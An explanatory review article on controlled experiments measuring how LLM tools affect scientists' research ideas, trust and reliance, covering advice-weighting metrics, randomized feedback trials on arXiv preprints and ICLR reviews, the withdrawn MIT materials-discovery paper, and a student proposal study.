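# How AI Tools Affect Researchers' Ideas and Trust: What Controlled Studies Show

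## How do experiments measure novelty, trust and reliance?

Research ideation is the stage at which scientists form questions, hypotheses and study plans. Many scientists now do part of this work, some of them daily, with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers prompts in writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Scientists ask them to propose research directions, summarise papers and check drafts. A small number of experiments have studied how this affects scientists. They test whether the ideas get better or only look better, and whether people notice when the model is wrong.

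*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 studies of LLMs in idea work, with five from 2022, 19 from 2023 and 37 from 2024. It places six under scientific research, ranging from general idea generation to hypotheses in social psychology and materials science. The others cover design, writing, visual media, teaching and idea work in general. Much of the evidence on AI and ideas therefore comes from people who are not scientists, so it helps to check who took part before applying a result to a laboratory.

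### What the tool does and who scores the result

When a researcher types in a topic or rough question, the model writes a plausible response word by word, using patterns from its training text. This basic process doesn't compare the idea with published work, so many research tools add software that searches a database of papers and copies relevant abstracts or passages into the prompt. The model then writes from those as well as from its training. Literature summaries work the same way, with the papers as the main input. In both cases, the prose is about as fluent when the content is wrong or ten years old.

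Li and colleagues split idea work into seven stages and found that people use LLMs mostly to generate and refine ideas. Far fewer studies looked at using LLMs to set the scope of a problem, organise background material, or choose among candidate ideas.

Novelty is how far an idea departs from what is already known. Feasibility is how likely it is that someone can carry it out with the methods, data, time and money available. Experimenters can seldom search everything ever written to test an idea's novelty, or run the study to test its feasibility, so they ask people to rate it. A rater reads a short description of the idea and scores it on a numbered scale, commonly of five, seven or ten points, with separate scores for novelty, feasibility and often importance or overall quality.

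Novelty ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In some studies, participants rate their own ideas, which measures how they feel about them. Others recruit specialists, who are slow and expensive but have read the literature. Students and online workers are cheaper, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score ideas in place of an expert) is cheaper still. A rater who hasn't read a paper can give a high novelty score to an idea copied from it, so these ratings measure only perceived novelty. Even specialists often disagree about the same idea, so careful studies collect several ratings for each one.

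### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Experimenters measure trust by questionnaire. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from older research on automation, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The study's participants rated four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI," on a seven-point scale.

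Reliance is whether the person then adopts the output or changes their own answer to match it. Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option. The customer might also trust the adviser in general but decide that this particular tip is bad.

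*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The two are related, but self-reported reliance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so a study that uses only a trust questionnaire has not measured reliance.

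Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice is right. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that to add anything to the AI, a person has to follow it if and only if it is correct, and experiments keep finding that people cannot do this dependably. For outputs that are neither right nor wrong, such as research plans, over-reliance also includes taking the AI's version when the person's own was better.

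### Scoring how far people follow advice

The usual experiment has three steps. The participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Where the answers are numbers, the standard score is weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

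Suppose a reviewer rates an idea 4 out of 10, sees that an AI system gave it 8, and settles on 7. The reviewer has moved three of the four points, so the weight on advice is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it outright scores 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a useful review of these measures, prints the fraction upside down.)

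Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the score is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it is also unstable when the two are close. For example, a reviewer who starts at 7 and sees an 8 scores 2 if they end at 9 and −2 if they end at 5, though neither change is very strange. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can pull the average towards the middle and hide how strongly the advice influenced people.

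The formula doesn't show whether 0.75 is too much. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) explains that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen other person should generally move halfway towards it, but that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way. Halfway is sensible when adviser and judge are about equally good. If the AI rates ideas much better than the reviewer does, 0.75 may be too little, and if it rates them worse, 0.75 is over-reliance.

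Schemmer and colleagues built a pair of scores that do take account of who was right. They are easiest to apply to yes-or-no judgements:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

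For an invented example, let a reviewer judge whether each of 100 proposed experiments is feasible, and let later attempts have settled the truth.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Relative AI reliance is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent. Relative self-reliance is 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. This reviewer usually keeps a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong, but corrects a wrong answer less than half the time when the advice is right.

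Both scores exclude the 60 cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can observe whether the advice had any effect there. Including them can make over-reliance look much more common than it is. The reviewer ended up with the AI's wrong answer 18 times, and an experimenter who recorded only final answers would count all 18 as over-reliance, even though in 15 of them the reviewer had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice.

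With the AI's help, the reviewer improved from 60 right answers to 67, but the AI alone would have got 70. The reviewer avoided 12 of the AI's errors but rejected 15 of its correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for people who, with the AI's help, do better than both they and the AI would alone, so the reviewer doesn't qualify. A looser sense of the term, judged case by case, is more common elsewhere.

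Their own experiment shows why it helps to score relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. They recruited 200 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 per cent but barely changed relative self-reliance (72 against 69 per cent, a gap well within chance). Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so the change in behaviour did not show up in reported trust. However, people are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, which leaves them little basis for telling good advice from bad.

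Other kinds of explanation have done worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighting alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have pushed people towards the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and measuring only relative AI reliance would have made them look successful. A single combined score can also make a tool look better than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice only about 40 per cent of the time, with or without explanations.

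These scores are poorly suited to research ideas because they require an answer key, and a new hypothesis may not have one for years. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or online workers, and most used classification tasks with a fixed right answer. The scores work much better for screening papers or catching errors in a summary than for choosing a research question, where experimenters must instead count how many suggestions people adopt or measure how much their ratings change.

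Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues concede that it may make people cling to their first answer, and that it may reduce over-reliance compared with ordinary use, where people often see the AI's answer before thinking of their own. The excluded cases, in which the person and the AI agree, can also cause problems in real research. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

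### What each design can prove

In a between-subjects experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns each person to one condition, as in a randomized controlled trial. With enough people, the groups differ at the start only by luck, so if they differ by more than that at the end, the experimenter can attribute the difference to the condition. Because people vary so much, these experiments need many participants, and a small one can easily miss a real effect.

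A within-subjects study compares each person with themselves, which removes variation between people and makes small samples workable. Rosbach and colleagues needed only 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. The AI improved their estimates overall, but experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7 per cent. Because everyone worked alone first, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time. The two-week gap was meant to let participants forget the images, and having half of them start with the AI would have been a further safeguard.

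Swapping the order does not solve everything, because people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They split the overall effect into the sum of an immediate effect, from getting help for the first time, and a habituation effect, which is whatever long use adds or takes away. They also define a skilling effect, the difference in performance between someone whose tool has been taken away and someone who never had it.

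A trial that randomly switches the AI on and off for the same researcher can overestimate the AI's benefit, because relying on the AI may weaken the researcher's own judgement in the unaided cases. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Their mathematics assumes a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation per case, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot, though they think the concepts do.

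Some experiments vary only the label on a piece of advice to measure how its stated source affects people's reliance on it. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. Average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. Because the advice was identical, the label caused the difference. Other experiments hide who wrote an idea so that raters' opinions of AI can't affect their scores. These blind studies can show whether the ideas themselves are better, while labelled studies can show how people treat ideas when they know the source, as most working scientists do.

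Field experiments randomize access to a tool among people doing their real jobs. Their results transfer more easily to ordinary work, but the experimenter has less control over what people do. When an organisation releases a tool in phases for practical reasons, the staggered timing can sometimes substitute for randomization.

A before-and-after survey is the weakest design. If scientists adopt an AI tool and report having more ideas a year later, the cause may be the tool, a new grant, a better model, or the enthusiasm that led them to adopt it. Surveys can show what scientists do and believe, but they are poor evidence of why.

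### Compared with what?

If doctoral students who use an AI tool write better research proposals than a control group, the meaning of that result depends almost entirely on what the control group had. A tool can easily do better than one alternative and worse than another. If the control students had no help, the result shows that the tool is better than nothing, and perhaps any help would have been. If they had web search, it shows what the AI adds to something every scientist already has. If they had a plain chatbot, the gain comes from whatever the special tool adds, such as a paper database or a structured series of prompts. If they had a human partner, the trial tests whether the tool can stand in for a colleague.

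In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of "human uplift," the policy term for how AI access affects human performance. Some of these trials find no improvement. One interviewee observed that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived, so no control group was ever free of technology. The problem gets worse as companies build AI into search engines and word processors, because a strict no-AI condition then doesn't resemble how people normally work.

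*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for stating a result. A well-scoped claim names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Claims that do not fit the template, including most press summaries of AI research, usually go further than the study did.

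### What can go wrong in a trial

The same guidelines group the dangers under five principles and derive 33 recommendations from them. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following the recommendations improves research, but the dangers are familiar to people who run these trials.

The problem most specific to AI is that the tool being tested can change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a model that began refusing many more requests while the team was preparing a study, after an update they could not undo. If all participants switch to the new version at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the comparison becomes unreliable. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the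 whole study, which requires the AI company's cooperation.

Some participants in control groups also cheat by opening a chatbot in another tab, which is easier than getting hold of the experimental drug in a drug trial. This narrows the measured difference between the groups. Ideas spread between people too, especially within one laboratory or class. Some teams monitor AI use or hand out restricted laptops, and some offer an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to breaking the rules.

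Participants mostly can't be blinded, because they know when they are talking to an AI. Someone who expects it to help may work harder, or less hard. Experimenters can at least blind the raters and data analysts. Participants also vary in their skill with AI. One interviewee expected novices to gain little at first, but more after six months of learning the tool. Results therefore become outdated as models improve and people get better at using them. Rerunning a human trial on a newer model means recruiting everyone again.

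According to the guidelines, AI can raise scores by making text more fluent or longer without improving the underlying ability. A panel that gives AI-assisted proposals higher novelty ratings may therefore be rewarding the prose.

Small samples make all of these measurements noisier. The 16 trials that came up in Paskov and colleagues' interviews ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. For a new claim about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the common 0.05. This means that if the AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The gain from highlighting in the hotel-review experiment had a p-value of 0.05, which is suggestive by the newer standard. Many published results on AI assistance are supported by evidence of about that strength.

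## Do researchers take up the suggestions AI gives them?

Scientists do ask AI for suggestions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were still exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they are probably keener users than most scientists. The data cover only the conversations, so they don't show whether scientists pursued the directions the model proposed, or would have pursued them anyway.

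Testing whether researchers take up AI suggestions requires an experiment that gives suggestions to some researchers and withholds them from others. Two teams have run large trials of this kind, but both tested comments on text participants had already written, not proposals for new research.

### Feedback by email

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a trial using manuscripts from arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post their papers, often before a journal has reviewed them (preprints). They collected 34,340 manuscripts first posted between January and June 2024, sorted them into 150 fields, and randomly assigned each one to treatment or control within its field. This stratified assignment prevents one group from getting many more of the astrophysics papers by chance, which would matter if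 astrophysicists revise their papers more often than other researchers.

Wang and colleagues dropped 3,320 of these manuscripts because new versions had been posted before the feedback went out, and the feedback dealt with the first version. That left 15,542 manuscripts in the treatment group and 15,478 in the control group. Dropping these papers can't have favoured either group, because nobody had received feedback when the new versions were posted.

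Authors in the treatment group got an email with a private link to a web page about their own paper. The page held a review of the paper, some alternative titles and a grammar check, all of which an LLM had written from fixed prompts. Control authors got nothing. The emails went out in June and August 2024, one to five months after the papers first appeared. (The abstract speaks of feedback for more than 31,000 preprints and 45,000 researchers, but those totals include the control group. Only about half of the papers had authors who got an email.)

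Every author in the treatment group got the same kind of feedback, so the result, unlike that of a user survey, doesn't depend on who chose to use AI or who was good at writing prompts.

In the month after delivery, authors in the treatment group posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper, against 0.039 in the control group. That is a 12.55 per cent increase, or about five extra revisions per thousand papers and roughly 75 across the whole treatment group. Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts it near 0.03, with a plausible range for the increase of about 1 to 24 per cent. Under the 0.005 standard for new claims, this result would count as suggestive, even with 31,000 manuscripts.

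Wang and colleagues also compared the old and new versions of the papers, sorting the edits into substantive ones and surface ones, such as wording, typos and formatting. The two groups barely differed in surface edits, even though the package included a grammar check. Treated authors made somewhat more substantive changes, for example to passages about ethics or novelty, but Wang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and the differences only "directional", meaning that they lean one way but aren't firmly established. In their discussion, they make the stronger claim that the feedback "prompted substantive revisions". The evidence for more revisions is better than the evidence for deeper ones, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new versions were better papers.

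Wang and colleagues also followed authors for a year to see whether they began to use LLMs in their own writing. They ran the abstracts of each author's later preprints through a detector that estimates what fraction of a text an LLM probably wrote, and kept only authors whose earlier work had scored 0.1 or less. Over the next twelve months the treated authors averaged 0.150 and the controls 0.142, a relative increase of 5.29 per cent (p < 0.05). The controls had also started at 0.1 or below, so most of the rise happened without any email. Detectors like this one make many mistakes, especially on text by non-native English speakers, but random assignment should spread those mistakes evenly between the groups. The scores only estimate how much of the prose an LLM wrote, so they can't show whether authors also began to take research ideas from one.

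### Being sent feedback and reading it

These figures describe the effect of being *sent* feedback. Some authors surely never opened the email, but Wang and colleagues still count them in the treatment group. This approach, called intent-to-treat analysis, is the right way to protect a randomized comparison, because people who open an email from strangers about their paper are probably more interested in feedback, or less busy, than those who delete it. However, it understates the effect on authors who read the feedback.

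If the email has no effect on people who don't read the feedback, then

$$\text{effect of reading} = \frac{\text{effect of being sent feedback}}{\text{share of people who read it}}$$

The main text doesn't report how many authors opened the link, so the feedback could have strongly affected a few people or weakly affected many. If one in ten opened it, all five extra revisions per thousand papers came from the hundred papers whose authors read the feedback. That is 50 extra per thousand, which would more than double the normal rate of 39 per thousand. If half opened it, the increase is only 10 per thousand, or about a quarter.

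The formula also fails if the email itself prompts revisions. An author who hasn't thought about a preprint for three months might see the subject line, remember a mistake and post a correction without clicking on anything. A trial can measure this effect by sending a third group an email with no feedback in it. Wang and colleagues decided against that because researchers might dismiss such an email as spam. They argue that a mere reminder wouldn't have led to deeper revisions or to more LLM use a year later, so the recipients must have engaged with the content. This argument is fairly weak, because the evidence for deeper revisions is only directional, and an email announcing that an LLM has reviewed your paper could easily interest you in LLMs even if you don't read the review.

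Uptake was far higher when the feedback arrived in the middle of the work. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. They split the papers into three equal groups and selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback, which gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a chain of five LLMs checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, then posted comments that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the comments and were free to ignore them.

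Reviewers updated 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4 per cent of the control reviews. That 17-point gap isn't quite a fair comparison, because 3,521 of the reviews selected for feedback, about 16 per cent, never got any. (Thakkar and colleagues put this at under 8 per cent, which is the share of all reviews, selected or not.) The system had rated most of those reviews good enough already, so the ones that did get feedback were worse on average. A strict comparison needs all 22,467 selected reviews. Even if reviewers updated none of the 3,521, the update rate would be 22.4 per cent, still 13 points above the control group.

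Nearly one in ten reviewers in the control group changed a review without being prompted. Without a control group, such changes would have looked like effects of the AI.

Reviewers who updated their reviews didn't necessarily take all of the advice. Each review that got feedback received three or four comments on average, so the system made roughly 57,000 to 76,000 suggestions. Reviewers incorporated 12,222 of them, or about one in five. Updated reviews grew by about 80 words, and researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative. Across everyone selected for feedback, including those who didn't update, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. The 80-word figure partly reflects who chose to update, since people who submitted early, and were perhaps more conscientious, updated more often.

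Reviewers may have responded so much more than the arXiv authors did because they had written their text only an hour earlier, had a deadline ahead of them, and got specific comments on a short document through a website they were already using. The arXiv authors got an email from strangers about a paper they had finished months before. The conference system also required less of reviewers, because Thakkar and colleagues designed it to improve points the reviewer had already made and deliberately kept it from suggesting new ones. Their trial therefore shows that researchers accept editing advice from an LLM fairly readily, but not that they would take a research question from one.

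Researchers seem less likely to accept a suggestion that contradicts a judgement they have already made. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled social media data themselves, then saw an AI system's labels and could revise their own. They changed about 16 per cent of their labels on average, and still disagreed with the AI on about 52 per cent at the end. If every change was to the AI's label, they first disagreed on about 68 per cent and adopted the AI's label in roughly a quarter of those cases. They might have made some of these changes without the AI, as reviewers in the ICLR control group did. Having to answer first may also have made them more reluctant to change their labels.

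Both large trials used models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones, and better feedback might persuade more people. The arXiv experiment would also be hard to repeat in the same form, because many authors now have an LLM review a draft before they post it, so a control group would include people who had already had AI feedback.

### Which researchers responded

Wang and colleagues split the arXiv sample in four ways: by whether any contacted author worked in a country where English is an official language, how many references the first version cited, the authors' h-index, and the length of their careers. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The table gives the increase in the group that responded more and the p-value for the other group, where the effect was never clearly different from zero.

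| Group that responded more | Increase in revisions | Opposite group, p | Increase in later LLM use | Opposite group, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author in an English-speaking country | 19.9% | 0.98 | 8.20% | 0.61 |
| Fewer references | 26.4% | 0.63 | 6.34% | 0.12 |
| Lower h-index | 20.2% | 0.31 | 6.98% | 0.33 |
| Shorter career | 18.9% | 0.28 | 6.16% | 0.22 |

A significant effect among junior researchers and a non-significant one among senior researchers don't establish that AI feedback affects the two groups differently. Suppose the feedback adds 7 revisions per thousand papers among juniors (standard error 3.3) and 3 per thousand among seniors (standard error 3). The junior effect has a p-value of about 0.03 and the senior effect about 0.32. But the difference between them is 4, with a standard error of about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than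 a third of the time. Showing that seniority matters would require testing the difference directly, and the main text reports no such test.

The result for language is the most convincing, since the estimated effect among authors in English-speaking countries was almost exactly zero (p = 0.98). The four splits also overlap. A first-time author in Brazil may also have a short career, a low h-index and a short reference list, so the four rows are not independent confirmations.

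The main text doesn't report effects for individual fields either, and the trial was too small to detect any but very large ones. The sample covers 150 fields, with an average of about 100 papers per field in each group, and at the normal rate of revision those 100 papers would produce about four new versions in a month. Stratifying by field keeps the overall comparison fair, but each field still has too few papers to compare, say, physicists with economists.

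### The materials paper that MIT disowned

A result from 2024 pointed the other way, with the best scientists gaining most. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, on arXiv that November. According to its abstract, reprinted in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2024), a large American firm had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and raised product innovation by 17 per cent. The output of top researchers nearly doubled, while the bottom third saw little benefit.

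The study would have been the best evidence available on AI in a working laboratory, because it had a large sample of practising scientists, random timing and outcomes that matter. People discussed it widely, although no journal had published it.

After a confidential internal review, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* on 16 May 2025. MIT wrote that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Its disciplinary committee had directed the author to withdraw the paper from arXiv, but the author had not done so, so MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the author had submitted the paper. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who were acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, said that they had raised concerns with the university and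 that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

MIT didn't explain what was wrong with the data. It cited student privacy laws and its own policy for keeping the outcome of the review confidential, and said that the author was no longer at MIT. arXiv later removed the paper. Its reasons were concerns about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the study. Toner-Rodgers had not replied to The Atlantic's request for comment when the note was written.

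The paper therefore provides no evidence for the 44 per cent figure or for the claim that strong scientists gain most. Even a small weight would be unjustified, because a reader can't adjust a number for bias without some reason to think that the data exist and are what the author described. The figures still appear in older articles and forecasts about AI and science, and any argument that relies on them needs another source.

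### Does experience protect?

If senior researchers really do respond less to AI feedback, the arXiv trial is consistent with several explanations. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that established researchers already have colleagues who criticise their drafts, so an LLM's comments add little. Their papers may also contain fewer things to fix. They may get more email and open less of it, or dislike AI and ignore whatever it produces. Or they may have read the feedback carefully and decided, correctly, that it was poor.

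The number of suggestions people accept doesn't show whether they are using good judgement or resisting suggestions in general. Suppose two professors each receive the same 20 suggestions, ten good and ten bad, and each accept six. One accepts six good ones. The other accepts three good and three bad, more or less at random, because they don't take AI seriously enough to read closely. Both seem equally cautious compared with a student who accepts twelve, but only the first professor is using experience to screen out bad suggestions. The second rejects seven bad suggestions but also seven good ones. A trial can distinguish the two professors only if someone has determined which suggestions are good, and nobody did that for the feedback on the arXiv manuscripts.

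There is also evidence from other professions that experts are easier to influence than they believe. Requarth (2026) collects several examples in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, an essay for the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences leaned towards the number on the dice, although they could see that it was irrelevant. In another example, experimenters altered the prices in house listings, which swayed the valuations of estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

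In the mammography study, which is closer to AI advice, fifty professionals read breast X-rays with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they had the software. One plausible reason is that a strong reader would have caught a faint tumour alone but relaxes when the software leaves it unmarked, whereas a weaker reader would have missed it anyway. Six people are weak evidence about experts in general, but the finding fits Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, in which trained pathology experts sometimes gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from an AI.

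None of these people were scientists choosing what to study, and the dice and house-price experiments measured only a brief effect on a single numerical estimate. But they undermine the argument that people would notice if AI were influencing them. Requarth begins with a neuroscientist who isn't worried about using AI feedback on grant proposals because her mind is "active" while she reads it, and the estate agents would probably have expressed similar confidence in their own judgment.

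Requarth argues that an expert may be good at spotting a wrong suggestion but much worse at noticing that a series of suggestions has changed which problems seem worth thinking about. For example, a researcher who gets LLM feedback that a grant proposal neglects sex differences in mice may reject the proposed fix but still spend the afternoon on the topic. In one experiment Requarth describes, people wrote essays on contested topics such as the death penalty while an AI system offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions shifted in the direction of the bias, most of them didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference. Knowing more about AI might not help either. Among people who used ChatGPT on law-school admission questions, those who knew more about AI were more confident about how well they had done and less accurate in judging it.

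The participants in those studies were mostly members of the public, and Requarth accepts that scientists may be more resistant. Science may attract people who are hard to sway, or train them to be. But no one has followed scientists who use AI in their own field over time to look for changes they don't notice, and the arXiv trial would have missed such changes. It would have counted a senior physicist as unaffected if they read the feedback and revised nothing, but began to worry about a question it had raised.

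Some of the data for a better test may already exist. Wang and colleagues collected a year of later preprints from authors in both groups, but used them only to estimate how much of each abstract an LLM had written. Comparing the topics of those abstracts between treated and control authors would show whether the feedback changed what researchers chose to work on next. However, a single email in 2024 probably had too small an effect to detect, and a trial with regular feedback over several years would be much more informative.

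## Do researchers working with AI produce better research proposals?

The arXiv and ICLR trials gave researchers comments on text they had already written. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, studied an earlier stage, when people have a question and must design a study to answer it. Thirty-five student teams wrote one-page research proposals in machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Eighteen teams worked with an AI system, and 17 had only human members. Each team submitted a first version and a revised one a week later, for a total of 70 proposals.

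The teams worked on 20 set questions. Some were current research problems, such as how to stop LLMs making things up or how to tell whether a company trained a model on a particular text. Others were closer to coursework, such as building a model to predict house prices. Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five criteria and for overall quality, then ranked the proposals that answered the same question.

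The table shows the average differences in points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Rating | AI teams minus human teams | Revised version minus first version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.04 (−0.31 to 0.40) | +0.18 (0.07 to 0.30) |
| Novelty | +0.19 (−0.19 to 0.58) | +0.21 (0.05 to 0.37) |
| Feasibility | −0.22 (−0.57 to 0.14) | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) |
| Soundness | +0.25 (−0.06 to 0.57) | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) |
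| Detail and clarity | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.21) | +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.27) |
| Breadth of application | −0.16 (−0.48 to 0.16) | +0.04 (−0.03 to 0.10) |

The two kinds of team produced proposals of almost the same overall quality. The AI teams' proposals scored higher on novelty and lower on feasibility, but both intervals include zero, so chance could easily have produced either difference. The pattern would not be surprising if it were real. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots expert ratings of proposals from an earlier study, and the ideas rated more novel tended to be rated less feasible. A team with a bolder idea would probably lose some points for feasibility whether or not it had used AI.

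Revision helped more clearly. Scores rose from 3.39 to 3.52 for the AI teams and from 3.29 to 3.53 for the human teams, and the difference between those gains was well within chance (p = 0.58). Most of the improvement was in novelty. Every team revised, so the study can't separate the benefit of rewriting from that of having another week to think, though the distinction usually matters little in practice.

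AI may have affected the proposals even though the study found no significant difference. The interval for overall quality includes both an AI benefit of 0.40, more than twice the gain from a week's revision, and a loss of 0.31. Judging by the width of that interval, a study of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

### Why the comparison can't settle cause

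The bigger problem is that AI teams and human teams mostly answered different questions, and only one of the 20 questions had proposals from both. A plan to predict house prices will probably look feasible and a little dull whoever writes it, while a plan to recover the prompt behind an LLM's answer will probably look novel and risky. If one group happened to get more questions of the first kind, its scores would reflect that. The reviewers' rankings don't help, because they only compare proposals for the same question. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the differences as associations in their sample, not as effects of AI. They found no link between a question's difficulty and its scores, which is mildly reassuring, but with only 20 questions across three levels of difficulty, they could have detected only a large one.

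The study's questionnaires list 19 people on the 18 AI teams and 31 on the 17 human teams, which suggests that a typical AI team was one student with a model and a typical human team was a pair. This is a guess, because five students couldn't be matched to a team and others may not have answered. If it is right, equal quality is a fairly good result for the AI, since one student with a model did about as well as two. But every student had a human or AI partner, so it may be that neither kind of partner improved the proposals.

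The participants were undergraduates and graduate students working on questions they hadn't chosen. A practising scientist starts with a familiar problem, a budget, some equipment and a sense of what their colleagues have tried. On the same questions, the undergraduates' proposals ranked higher than the graduate students'. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences between the two cohorts, such as language background, may explain this. Alternatively, one-page proposals may leave little room for research training to show, in which case they may not show much of what AI adds either. The study doesn't report how many reviewers read each proposal or which model the AI teams used, so it is hard to say which generation of AI the result describes.

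### What the students expected and what they found

Students filled in one questionnaire before the project and another after it. Chen and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 5 and compared the averages for students on the AI teams.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness across six research tasks | 3.25 | 3.57 | +0.32 |
| Improvement to people's research-design abilities | 3.22 | 3.43 | +0.21 |
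| Trust in the AI's recommendations | 2.73 | 2.93 | +0.20 |
| Severity of problems with AI | 3.47 | 3.34 | −0.12 |
| Overall attitude | 4.29 | 4.20 | −0.09 |
| Confidence in using AI in research | 3.71 | 3.50 | −0.21 |
| Speed-up of research ideation | 3.53 | 3.21 | −0.32 |
| Human effort needed to fix the output | 3.60 | 3.21 | −0.39 |

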